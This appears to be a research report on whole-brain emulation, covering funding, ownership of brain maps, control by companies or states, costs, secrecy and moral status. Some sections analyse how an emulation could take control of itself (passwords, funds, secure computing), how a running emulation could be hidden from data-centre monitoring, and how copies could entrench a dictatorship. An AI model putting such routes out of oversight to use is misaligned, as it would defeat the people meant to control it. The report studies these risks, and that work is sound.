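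Brain-computer interfaces have much clearer political support. Beijing's five-year plan, released in March 2026, lists them as a core future industry alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion, according to Dawn's *Expert hopes China will embrace brain-computer tech in 3-5 years* (2026). More than ten trials of implants were under way, mostly to help people who are paralysed or have lost a limb, and some provinces already covered certain treatments through public health insurance. A few companies have goals beyond treatment, including NeuraMatrix, which came out of Tsinghua University and openly aims to make healthy people cleverer. Recordings from implants could eventually help modellers check an emulation, but an implant samples only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons.

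Qiyuan Lab in Beijing attracts suspicion because Liao Xiangke, a major general in the People's Liberation Army, runs it. China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* reports that the lab created a "bio-intelligence" department in early 2023 and has since advertised for brain-imaging specialists, interns in biological experiments and someone to supervise an animal-testing facility. This could be the start of research on computing with living tissue, but a laboratory would need the same staff to test implants in animals, and none of the adverts that China Brief describes involve growing neurons to do calculations. Liao named language models as the laboratory's main focus in 2024.

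CSET is right that the Chinese state pays for several approaches to general AI, including some that Western AI companies mostly ignore. But that doesn't mean China has a large emulation programme. Most of the work in the table is medicine, basic science or ordinary AI, and only one project really tries to reproduce an animal's nervous system, that of a worm. Hannas and colleagues want the US government to set up a body to monitor Chinese technology, which gives them some reason to include a wide range of work. They have also been careful in their conclusions, and in 2020 they found no sign that brain research was about to give China a breakthrough in AGI.

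### Companies and charities

Some of the most important work for emulation happens outside government programmes. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, runs the Janelia Research Campus, whose scientists can spend years on one map without applying for outside grants. Davi Bock's laboratory there took the 21 million images used to map the female fly's brain. The Allen Institute in Seattle, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2003, helped produce the MICrONS data and builds detailed models of mouse cortex.

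Google's connectomics group, which sells no products, writes software for tracing neurons and works with outside laboratories that have the tissue and the microscopes, as it did with Janelia on the male fly. Tracing neurons and correcting the results is the most expensive step in mapping a large brain, so this one company has a lot of influence over what can be mapped, and it could lose interest in the work.

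Wellcome, the British foundation, estimated the cost of a mouse connectome in 2023, but the estimate did not commit it to funding one. E11 Bio is trying to lower that cost. It is a "focused research organisation", a non-profit with a fixed technical goal and full-time engineers, for work that is too large for a university laboratory and too far from a product for investors. People connected with E11 have suggested that $150 million and three years could produce several mouse connectomes. Schons's own budget is $300–500 million. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that emulation needs more focused research organisations, and the Human Brain Project's experience with scattered grants supports their argument. The Fieldcrest Foundation, which paid for their survey, is one of the few funders to have explicitly funded work on emulation.

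Eon Systems, which released the virtual fly, is unusual in stating human emulation as a goal. The Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, which a Chinese gaming billionaire and his wife founded in 2016, mainly supports brain research and implants. According to Hannas and colleagues, the questions it hopes to address one day include uploading as a route to immortality.

Brain-preservation organisations have a more direct interest in personal emulation, because their customers hope to be revived. Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit in Oregon, preserves and stores people's brains after legal death. Nectome, an American startup interested in uploading, wanted to preserve brains so well that someone could later recover the memories in them. The US National Institute of Mental Health awarded it $960,000, but the grant was for developing ways to preserve and image whole brains, which have ordinary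 scientific uses. In 2018 the public learned that Nectome planned to use its method on terminally ill customers, which would kill them, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its part in the research.

The balance may shift further towards private funders. The 33 neuroscientists surveyed by The Transmitter get about 60% of their funding from governments, and many hope to get more from other sources. Researchers also told the magazine that funding cuts could push the field towards industry. A company can direct a large team towards one product more easily than a grant committee can, but it has less reason to publish what it finds.

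### Who owns the maps?

The institution that makes a brain map usually owns it and decides how others may use it. When an American university collects data with a federal grant, it normally owns the data, and the government gets the right to use and publish it.

In practice, the large connectomes are very open. Janelia releases its fly maps under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, even for profit, as long as they give credit. The virtual fly shows how a company can build on a map that others made. Janelia's charity paid for the images of the female fly, other laboratories and volunteers turned them into a map, and Schons recounts that Philip Shiu used it to build his brain model as a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Eon then put the model in a virtual body, without having to image a fly's brain itself.

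A licence that requires only credit lets companies use the data without giving anything back. Flourish, which plans to run its own electron microscopes, can study every public connectome and keep its own maps private. This didn't matter much while universities and charities made all the best maps, but it would matter more if a company mapped the first mouse or human brain.

The BRAIN Initiative funds several public archives for different kinds of data, and *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* describes the difficulty of making them work together. Human data are harder to combine because some participants consent to open publication and others only to use by approved researchers. Google and Harvard put their images of a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue online for anyone to use. The tissue came from an epilepsy patient's operation. A sample that small reveals almost nothing about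 the donor's thoughts, but a scan of a whole brain might contain the person's memories, so consent to publish a surgical sample is a bad model for consent to publish a whole-brain scan.

Open data are also little help to scientists who want to map something new but have no microscope. Bock, now at the University of Vermont, leads a project to image small pieces of tissue for them, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The primate consortium plans a central hub in China that will supply imaging, tissue and a data-sharing platform. Members' access to these may come to depend on whoever runs the hub, particularly if relations between their governments worsen.

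### Does any government have a declared programme?

No government appears to have a declared programme to emulate a human mind. The Human Brain Project, which the EU funded for ten years and which has now ended, came closest. Its founder promised a cellular simulation of a human brain, but as a model for studying the brain and its diseases rather than as a digital person.

The survey's summary also suggests that no one fills this role. Its table of options for funders lists a "DARPA-style program", named after the US military's research agency, among the ideas for $100 million or more. Human emulation is in the last row, at over $10 billion. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 envisions a coalition of governments, charities and companies on the scale of the Human Genome Project, but doesn't expect one for about a decade or more.

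A government could make considerable progress towards whole-brain emulation without announcing that goal, because a mouse connectome, a primate atlas and a supercomputer simulation all have ordinary scientific uses. The clearest sign that a government had adopted the goal would be a single budget that paid for recording brain activity in a living mammal, mapping the same animal's whole brain, and turning the results into a running model.

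## Who would control the first human emulations, and what power would that give them?

If AGI comes before emulation, as most forecasts suggest, an AI company will probably control the first human emulations, unless a government takes them over. According to the best-known arguments, this control would give its holder a whole economy or a permanent dictatorship. Most of these arguments depend on cheap computing and slow progress in AI. At today's estimated running costs, an emulated worker would cost 40 to 200 times as much per hour as a hired human. Even so, a few copies of one trusted person could give whoever controls them a lot of power.

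### Who would hold what

Full control of a human emulation requires five things: a brain and its owner's consent, the scan, the model that turns the scan into a running emulation, the computers, and legal authority over the running copy. The table shows who might hold each in three cases.

| | Start-up or research consortium | National programme | AI company after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and consent | The donor, or an organisation that stores brains | Volunteers, or people the state can pressure | A volunteer or a paying customer |
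| Scan | Whichever laboratories own the microscopes | State laboratories | The company or its contractors |
| Model | Several institutions, with parts already public | The state, which could classify it | The company, because its AI worked it out |
| Computers | A cloud company | The state, on its own supercomputer | The company |
| Legal authority | Unclear, so contracts would decide | The state | The company, unless a government steps in |

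The last row is the least certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that emulated people will have no legally protected rights by default. Whoever owned the files and the computers would then decide what happened to the copy.

A start-up would depend on others for nearly everything. Schons describes brain emulation as work scattered across separate academic laboratories, and even Eon's virtual fly relied on other groups' work. To emulate a human brain, a start-up would also have to rent about 20,000 chips, which the cloud company could switch off. Dividing control this way gives several parties a veto, which protects against abuse by any one of them, but it could leave nobody clearly responsible for the emulated person.

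A government could hold all five. It can pay for the microscopes, buy a supercomputer with enough memory, and pass the law that defines the running copy's legal status. No government has announced such a programme, though.

An AI company with AGI would still have to find a donor and spend around $10 billion on microscopes and other equipment. But it would already have the computers, and its AI could do the neuroscience in which laboratories would otherwise be years ahead. So if AGI comes first, the third case becomes the most likely of the three.

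This is an inference, and the closest survey supports it only indirectly. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts who would produce "digital minds", meaning computers capable of subjective experience, ten years after the first one. The median answers were 65% for companies, 15% for governments, and 5% each for universities and open-source developers. But Caviola and Saad told the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system. The experts gave a brain simulation only a 15% chance of being first, although some expected AI to speed up emulation.

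The inference is also weak on motive, because a company whose AI already does everything a skilled worker can has little commercial reason to emulate one. Its first customer might be a rich person who hopes to survive death, or a government that wants a particular mind preserved. The contract with that customer would then determine how much control the company kept.

### Hanson's economy of copies

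Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the economic case for the value of emulations in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagines an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to lend a second copy of her the price of its computer, which the copy will repay from its wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would still be worth living, and she keeps agreeing to more copies until pay in her trade falls to the lowest she would accept. Even if most emulated lawyers refused such offers, a few willing ones could fill the market, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

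Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extended this to a whole economy. He expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. The first would be people at the peak of their careers, because scanning would destroy their brains and employers would want their skills immediately. He explained to Gizmodo how the market would set pay. In symbols, the wage for a job is

w = h + T/n + p,

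where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates to compete. Training that costs $1 million adds only $1,000 per copy if the employer makes 1,000 copies. Hanson expects nearly all wages to end up within about four times the cost of the hardware.

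Copying would also change how people work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of an emulated surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves that rested state, runs a copy until it gets tired, then deletes it and starts another, so no copy needs to sleep.

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans lose their jobs and live on their investments, since they own the land, shares and patents when the new economy begins. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) disputes Hanson's description of them as "marginalised", arguing that they would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge. That is true of humans as a group, but anyone who owned nothing and lived on wages would be ruined.

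Owning emulations might not stay profitable for long. Hanson thinks slavery would be possible but barely profitable, because free copies would work for little more than the cost of their hardware. Owning emulations would be most profitable at the beginning, when rivals had none and customers still paid human wages. If the hardware cost less than those wages, the owner would keep the difference.

### A staff vetted once

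A ruler may want emulations for their loyalty rather than their labour. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how to produce a large staff with the same known motives:

1. Save the state of one emulation.
2. Run copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly, to find out where its loyalties lie.
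3. Make as many copies of the approved state as there are jobs.
4. Delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one, before experience can change its values.

Shulman calls a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism". Such a group could staff an army, a police force and a civil service with like-minded copies, perhaps with a copy watching every resident outside the group. Its leaders could use it to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. It could also help states keep a treaty when they don't trust each other. Each state would contribute copies to a joint team of inspectors, which could look at everything, report only violations, and return to its saved state before it could pass on any secrets.

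The copies would have to accept being deleted, and Shulman thinks enough people would. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death, especially if other copies would carry on their lives. Shulman also expects market competition to favour such groups, because using each copy only when it is most alert could multiply output several times.

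In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that shared values are hard to maintain and don't guarantee good coordination. A copy that returns to its saved state forgets what it learned on the job, and there may be no way to merge the experience of many copies into one mind. Ordinary contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains, especially since an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy was made.

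Hanson's reply is a convincing argument that competition wouldn't produce one all-powerful group. It is less reassuring about a dictator, who would accept a guard who needs a new briefing every morning if that guard could never be made disloyal. The weaknesses that identical copies share are a better reason for a dictator to hesitate. An argument or bribe that won over one copy would probably win over all of them, and an enemy who stole a copy could practise on it until something worked.

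### Rulers who do not die

Dictatorships often weaken when the ruler dies or when soldiers and officials stop obeying. Emulation might remove both of these weaknesses. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, warns in its profile of the field that emulated people would not age or die, so they could keep one set of values in power for a very long time. In the worst case, the result would be a stable totalitarian state.

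Hanson also thinks emulation would make strong central rulers more practical. They could think faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies of themselves into the most sensitive jobs. They could also reassure doubters without revealing secrets. A copy of the ruler and a copy of the doubter would go into a sealed computer, where the ruler's copy would explain everything to the doubter's copy, and only a yes or no would come out.

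But an emulated ruler would still face some problems of succession. Two copies of a ruler would have equally good claims to power, and they would become different people as soon as they had different experiences. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with age, so that after a few centuries of experience an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. Going back to an earlier saved state would restore the ruler's flexibility but erase all memories formed since. Even so, a ruler could do enormous harm in a few centuries.

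### What 1,000 copies would cost

Suppose a company emulates a single trusted expert, whose time is worth $200 an hour, and wants as much work as 1,000 such experts would do in a year, working 2,000 hours each. The table uses the middle estimate, that running one emulation costs $40,000 an hour at any speed up to five times human speed.

| | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies at human speed | 200 copies at five times human speed |
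|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | none | 20 million | 4 million |
| Cost per hour of work | $200 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the year's work | $400 million | $80 billion | $16 billion |

The copies would cost 40 to 200 times as much as the people, even if the company paused them whenever they weren't working. Running all 1,000 at human speed would also use about half of the AI chips forecast to exist worldwide at the end of 2026.

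If each new expert would otherwise cost $1 million to train, copying one person about 1,000 times saves about $1 billion, which is small compared with a bill of $16 billion to $80 billion. Using only fresh, alert copies might triple the output per hour, but the copies would still cost at least 13 times as much as people. To match human wages, the price of a chip-hour would have to fall from $2 to between one and five cents.

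Costs could fall that far before anybody builds a human emulation. If the cost of running one halved every two years, an illustrative rate, it would fall 40-fold in about 11 years and 200-fold in about 15. The first human emulation is unlikely before the late 2040s, so copied workers might be affordable by the time they exist.

But AI would get cheaper too. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Evolution shaped the brain to fit inside a skull, control a body and survive on food, so we have no reason to expect it to be an efficient design for office work. A smaller network trained to imitate the emulation would inherit many of its human habits and limits, and might drift from the original over months or years.

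Hanson's economy therefore depends even more on slow AI progress than on cheap computing. He begins his 1994 article by assuming that AI is hard, and in his 2016 book he assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. If AGI comes first, employers will already have a cheaper alternative to both people and emulations.

### Which arguments still hold

The arguments that depend on huge numbers of copies fail because each copy would currently need too many chips. Assigning a separate copy to watch each of 10 million residents would take 200 billion chips, 5,000 times the number forecast for the end of 2026.

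Speed also matters less. Caplan worries that emulations would seize human property, because they would live through thousands of years in one of ours. He calculates that even a 0.5% chance of seizure in each of their generations adds up to about 40% per calendar year, over roughly 100 generations. At five times human speed, an emulation would live through only a fifth of a 25-year generation in a year, and the same reasoning would give a risk of about 0.1%.

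Another old worry was that emulation could arrive suddenly and put its first owner far ahead of everyone else. One participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* argued that engineers would be copying a finished technology, the brain, so a modest improvement in their tools could take them from nothing useful to a human-level mind. Another replied that what researchers learned about the brain along the way might speed up AI first. That would make a sudden jump from emulation less likely, because emulation would add little if AGI already existed.

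For loyalty, by contrast, a small number of copies might be enough. Running twenty copies for a year would cost about $7 billion, which a large state could afford. They could guard weapons codes, approve orders, or check the work of AI systems that nobody fully trusted. Their value would depend on how well developers had learned to make AI loyal. If AI would reliably obey its owner, a dictator could staff the police with AI for far less money, and emulation would add little to the danger. A copy of a trusted person might be worth almost any price if nobody could trust AI.

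*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a benevolent version of this idea, emulating AI safety researchers and running them faster. The hope is that a human emulation would be easier to trust than a language model. But faulty update rules could change a trusted person's character, and even healthy people can be selfish or cruel. Few people have held as much power as the copy would, so a person's past good behaviour may be a poor guide to how their copy would act.

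Identity is also a reason to choose emulation over AI, since no AI can replace somebody who wants to go on living. At $350 million a year, only governments and a few of the richest people could afford to run an emulation, and their continued power matters most to everyone else. Continuing someone's life requires an emulation of that particular person, and so does relying on loyalty the original had already proved. The first human emulations will probably be generic, so their owner would get the prestige and bear the expense, but most of the lasting political value might go to whoever managed to copy a particular person.

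Legitimacy is the weakest of the three. Some people might accept a ruling from an emulated judge more readily than one from an AI, but a living judge with AI assistants would be cheaper and have a clearer legal position. The exception is a founder or leader whose authority is personal and whose followers believe that the copy is the same person. Even those followers would have reason to wonder whether the people running the computers had edited the copy. Settling that would require an outside inspector with full access to the files, and a regime that had edited its leader would be unlikely to allow an inspection.

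### Could an emulation control itself?

An early emulation would have little chance of escaping its owner. It would fill a large data centre, so it could not move to ordinary computers, and its owner could restore an earlier state if it became rebellious. Caplan expects owners to copy only docile people. He also argues that owners could motivate emulations with threats or pain, because an emulation could not quit.

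Hanson suggests that emulations might also obey because they would have to suspect that any chance to rebel was a test. They would know that their owners sometimes test them in situations they cannot tell apart from real life.

Physical control of an emulation doesn't guarantee that its owner gets what they want. In a comment on Caplan's article, Hanson wrote that "controlling isn't always so easy" and pointed to how little control shareholders have over public companies. An owner who bought an emulation for its judgement might be unable to tell good advice from advice that served the emulation. Restoring an earlier state would erase whatever the emulation had learned since then, so the owner would hesitate to do that to an adviser with years of experience. If the emulation can suffer, tighter control would also wrong it more. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad,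 2025) treats such mistreatment as one of two dangers to avoid, alongside systems that threaten humanity.

An emulation would control itself only if it could prevent other people from pausing, copying or altering it. To do that, it would need the passwords, a secure place to run, and enough money to cover its running costs. An early emulation could not earn that much. At five times human speed and an expert's hourly rate, it would bring in about $1,000 an hour but cost $40,000 an hour to run. It would therefore need a fortune from its donor, held by trustees or a company that it directed. Legal rights would help it keep its money and computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights could also make a takeover easier by giving emulated people more legitimate power.

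The emulation most likely to control itself is therefore one whose donor was already powerful. Before the scan, a company founder could arrange for the copy to inherit the voting shares and passwords, and a head of state could put the data centre under the command of loyal officers. Either emulation would still depend on the technicians who kept its machines running, any of whom might be able to pause it, alter it and restart it without it noticing.

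## Could a human emulation be developed in secret?

Somebody could probably run a human emulation in secret, but scanning the brain would be much harder to hide. One running emulation would use about 3% as much power as the largest AI data centre. Scanning a brain in one year would require dozens of times as many specialised microscopes as the world makes annually. Hiding the scan would be easier for a government, or for a company whose robots could build the microscopes.

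### What outsiders could see

The table assumes the cheapest scanning method, expansion microscopy with faster optics, which nobody has yet demonstrated. Most of the figures are rough estimates from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

| Stage | What it takes | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a mouse first | 7 microscopes for a year | Almost nothing |
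| Working out the update rules | 60 to 6,000 microscopes and 5 to 500 automated cell-culture systems | Little at the low end, bulk orders at the high end |
| Scanning a human brain in a year | 16,000 microscopes and 1,500 to 4,000 staff | Orders for parts, hiring, a very large laboratory |
| Storing the images | 10 to 20 exabytes after compression | A big order for disks, but only about 0.1% of the world's storage |
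| Running one emulation | 20,000 AI chips | A fairly small AI data centre |

A secret project couldn't simply buy its microscopes. If manufacturers made 300 suitable ones a year and the project quietly bought a tenth of them, its microscopes would do about 15n² microscope-years of work in n years, assuming none wore out. At that rate, reaching the required 16,000 microscope-years would take 33 years. Buying all 300 every year would still take about ten years.

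The project would therefore have to build its own microscopes. The design is fairly simple (a laser, some optics, a camera and a moving stage), and the parts for each one cost $50,000 to $100,000. About 500 people could assemble 16,000 of them in a year if they could get enough cameras, lasers and precision stages. Orders for thousands of scientific cameras would be one of the clearest warning signs, though a government whose own factories make the parts wouldn't have to order them abroad.

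The 6,500 blocks of tissue in process at any time would fill about 27 litres, since a one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold is 1.6 centimetres wide. The memo's estimate of 25 to 30 cubic metres would require blocks 16 centimetres wide. The microscopes would need far more space. At two square metres each, they would cover 32,000 square metres, the area of a large but not unusual warehouse.

Staffing could also expose the project. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people who work directly on emulation, so a project that hired 50 of them would take more than a tenth of the field, and their colleagues would notice. Most of the other staff would be technicians and assembly workers, who could do their jobs without knowing what the tissue was for.

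Tests on mice would give little warning, because a neuroscience institute could run the seven microscopes needed to scan a mouse brain in a year without attracting attention. Tests on monkeys would be harder to hide. A macaque's brain is roughly a thirteenth the size of a human's, so scanning one would take about 1,200 microscope-years, and a team that wanted to test its methods on monkeys before trying a human brain would have to build hundreds of microscopes first. At the mouse stage, the best clue might be that researchers stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he guessed that the physicists who used to write them were working on a bomb.

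### Hiding a running emulation

Once the scan exists, there is much less for outsiders to see. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw 14 megawatts. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives an all-in figure of 1.37 kilowatts per chip, or about 27 megawatts in total. An emulation might need anywhere from 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which at that rate would draw 14 to 55 megawatts.

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. By November a site in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic use had overtaken it, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An emulation would use less than 3% of either site's capacity. It wouldn't stand out among smaller sites either, since developers have announced more than 350 data-centre campuses of over 100 megawatts since early 2021, according to Uptime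 Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

Outsiders do monitor data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how much computing a site contains, even for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts that site at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At the same ratio of power to computing, an emulation on Chinese chips would draw about 42 megawatts, a quarter of the site's power. This conversion is rough because it is based on processing speed, while an emulation is limited mainly by memory. Satellite images can show how big a data centre is, but not what its chips are calculating.

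The data centre's operator is better placed to detect an emulation. An emulation would fill the chips' memory without using the circuits that do most of a language model's arithmetic, and a cloud company that monitored its chips could notice this. But other scientific simulations might look similar, and an operator that was helping to hide the emulation would not report it.

Secrecy gets harder as the number of copies grows. The twenty trusted copies from the previous section would draw nearly 550 megawatts, more than half the capacity of the New Carlisle site. A thousand copies would draw about 27 gigawatts, too much for anyone to hide.

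### What automated laboratories would change

Robots could do most of the tissue handling, which would remove 1,000 to 2,000 people who might talk. According to the memo's estimate, the robots would cost about as much as the workers, on the order of billions of dollars. Buying that much equipment would look suspicious, as hiring that many people would, and the project would still need the microscopes.

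AI would help more with the analysis. With an efficient tracing method, software could trace all the neurons in about 30 chip-years, or one day on 11,000 H100s. If the software made almost no mistakes, the project wouldn't need a workforce of proofreaders too large to keep secret.

If AGI already exists, the scan may become easy to hide. An order for 16,000 microscopes is suspicious now only because the world makes so few. By then, automated factories might be making similar instruments in huge numbers for drug research, and an AI company would have many other reasons to buy cameras, lasers and robots. AGI will probably come before emulation, so inspectors may not be able to detect the first human scan by watching for large microscope orders.

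### Would a government project stay hidden?

Hanson doubts that any project could get far ahead in secret. Firms leak information, and he expects governments to recognise too late that emulation or AI is about to transform the world. He regards the Manhattan Project as a wartime exception. He also notes that governments tried to restrict encryption and supercomputers but could not do so for long.

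Shulman replied that the argument about leaks is weaker for large states, which start with a big share of the world's researchers and are better at keeping secrets. They also had much less to gain from restricting encryption than they would from keeping emulation or human-level AI to themselves. Even a temporary lead might be enough. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Shulman thinks four years would be a very long time to be the only country with such a technology. He conceded that software is easier to steal. Others in the debate pointed out that agencies such as IARPA and the National Security Agency (NSA) are responsible for noticing new technology, and that the NSA has a long record of extreme secrecy.

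The Manhattan Project gives some support to each side. It hid the work of more than 100,000 people from the public, many times the staff that a brain scan would need. But Soviet spies infiltrated it, so it failed to keep the secret from the most important rival. IARPA's record is also mixed. The agency took brain mapping seriously enough to commit $100 million to MICrONS, which counts against Hanson's view of governments. It then released the results for anyone to download.

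A private project might not stay in private hands. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expects the American military to seize advanced AI from the company developing it, unless the military is already ahead in secret. He lists three ways a company could avoid this: a sudden breakthrough that nobody expects, successful concealment, or a move to a country that will protect it. For emulation, a sudden breakthrough is unlikely because the scan alone takes months, and concealment would require hiding a warehouse full of microscopes. Moving abroad looks more practical, but the host government would then know about the project and could seize it instead.

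### Why states might race

Shulman and Armstrong explain why a government might want a secret lead in AI. They think AI-controlled weapons alone wouldn't upset the balance between great powers, since a country slightly behind could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They see the danger in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI and technological progress speeds up enormously. If progress became 20 times faster, a six-month lead would equal ten years of ordinary research, and the leader might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so leads of months or years are quite normal.

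States have more to gain from an agreement than they had with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable, and one more nuclear power is a limited threat to the others. An intelligence explosion would threaten every state, because the winner could dominate the rest or the AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. The race itself makes accidents more likely, because the winner gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk, which tempts each team to neglect safety. In Shulman and Armstrong's model, the risk depends on how many teams compete, how much luck affects their timing, how much speed they gain by being careless, and how strongly they prefer to make AI safe first.

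Checking compliance would also be harder than with nuclear weapons, which require rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every country that signed. Punishment might come too late, because a country that cheated successfully could become strong enough to ignore sanctions.

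*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) compares both emulations and designed AI to nuclear weapons, but the comparison fits emulations less well. At five times human speed, a six-month lead would give each copy two and a half years to work, at a cost of about $175 million. Twenty emulated researchers with two extra years wouldn't leave another country generations behind, especially if that country had AGI.

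A small lead would matter more if emulation came first and computing were cheap. In a debate quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, Hanson agreed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that there is a sharp threshold in how well an emulation runs, below which it isn't much use. A team slightly ahead could therefore have a working mind before its rivals had anything useful.

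Compliance would be easier to check than with AI, at least at first. The first scan needs a lot of specialised equipment, as enriching uranium does. Inspectors could look for it, but they would have to find it before the scan was finished. After that, the emulation is a file that anyone with a copy and 20,000 chips could run. Tomasik calls verification a historic weak point of nuclear arms control. He also quotes a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build.

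### Could a project seal itself off for safety?

Some people would instead want secrecy to keep AI companies from using what emulation research reveals about the brain. A project could try to do this by publishing nothing until it had a complete human emulation.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that developing an emulation in secret is very unlikely to work. The project would be huge and take many years, and people who left it would take their knowledge with them. Long before researchers could emulate a whole brain, they would have working models of parts of it, such as a piece of cortex, which an AI company could enlarge and train if it got hold of one. Even a rumour would help competitors, because they are more likely to look for a method once they know one exists.

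He also considers a project that deliberately avoids learning how the brain works. It would copy everything and, if the copy didn't work, shut down without sharing anything. He accepts that this is logically possible, for instance with a machine that could scan every atom. In practice, he expects the team to have gaps in its data and to fill them with small test models and machine learning, which would produce the knowledge it was trying to avoid.

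Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, gives a similar reason for thinking that emulation won't come before AGI. People working towards emulation would probably learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms for somebody to build brain-like AI first. But in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's post, he argues that a map of the whole brain would add little to this risk, because tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex are already public and a map is a snapshot that doesn't show learning as it happens.

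Another commenter objected that AI companies are improving their systems without brain research, so a leak would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen has a good answer, which is that people who want emulations to make the world safer assume an emulated person could do something important that AI can't. If they're right, the project would have to get that ability into a computer before it finished, and other people could take it.

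Benson-Tilsen's argument is convincing for a project that starts now and takes decades. The Manhattan Project had to stay secret for only about three years, and it still leaked. The argument is much weaker after AGI, when there may be little left for AI companies to learn from brains, and when AI could do the research in about a year with few people involved. Benson-Tilsen allows for something similar, writing that if Flourish or a similar group had already found the brain's main algorithms, a project would have less to leak and might finish quickly enough to stay secret.

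### Is it safer to work in the open?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively recommend the opposite policy of developing emulation with open scientific methods and open-source software. Their recommendation depends on computer security, particularly on whether computer owners can stop others from stealing computing time.

Stolen computing time would be worth far more in a world with emulations. A criminal who takes over someone's computers today might use them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. With emulation software, the criminal could run emulated workers on them, and an enemy state could run emulated soldiers or spies. Those copies could then break into more computers and run more copies there. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore expect emulation to be fairly safe if owners can protect their machines, and more likely to destabilise world politics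 if they can't.

The case for openness depends on computer security. If computers are secure, publishing the methods stops any one group from gaining a hidden lead, and everyone who wants to run an emulation still has to pay for the hardware. But if they are insecure, anyone who can break into a data centre could run the published software there. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards thinking that computers can be made secure enough.

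They wrote in 2014, before AI could do much of a hacker's work, and AI makes their view harder to rely on. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but they have to fix every serious one on every machine, while an attacker needs only one that works. Fixing a flaw also tends to take longer than finding it, because somebody has to write, test and install the repair without breaking anything else.

The size of an emulation makes a stolen copy harder to run in secret. An emulation needs around 20,000 powerful chips with very fast links between them, so a thief can't spread copies across thousands of hacked laptops. Few places have that many chips, and an owner who lost $40,000 of computing an hour would soon notice. Secret copies will become easier to run as computers improve.

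Theft of the file is a more immediate danger. A running emulation's full state is about 3.5 petabytes, which would take about a month to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The wiring data alone is about 2 petabytes and would fit on a hundred 20-terabyte disks, which an employee could smuggle out. The owner could prevent theft over the internet by keeping the emulation offline, but that wouldn't stop an employee from taking the disks.

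Eckersley and Sandberg recommend opening the methods and the software, not the contents of anybody's brain, so an open project could still keep its scans secret. Copying a published method still requires finding a donor and building thousands of microscopes, but someone who steals a finished scan can skip both steps and run the emulation without the scanned person's consent.

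## Would an emulated mind have moral status?

A faithful emulation of a human brain would probably have moral status, meaning that it would matter for its own sake and people would have duties towards it. The main doubt is whether it would be conscious, and nobody has a test to settle that. Several philosophers therefore recommend treating an emulation like the animal or person it copies until there is evidence against doing so. This rule would be hard to follow, because failed human emulations might need years of care and many useful safety tests would be abuse if anyone did them to a person.

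### The argument and its opponents

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, start from the idea that if two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They then argue that some possible AIs would not differ from people in any relevant way. Applied to emulation, the argument goes like this:

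1. Humans have moral status because of features of their minds, such as the ability to feel, want and plan.
2. A faithful emulation of a human brain would have the same features.
3. Beings with the same relevant features have the same moral status.
4. So a faithful emulation would have the same moral status as a human.

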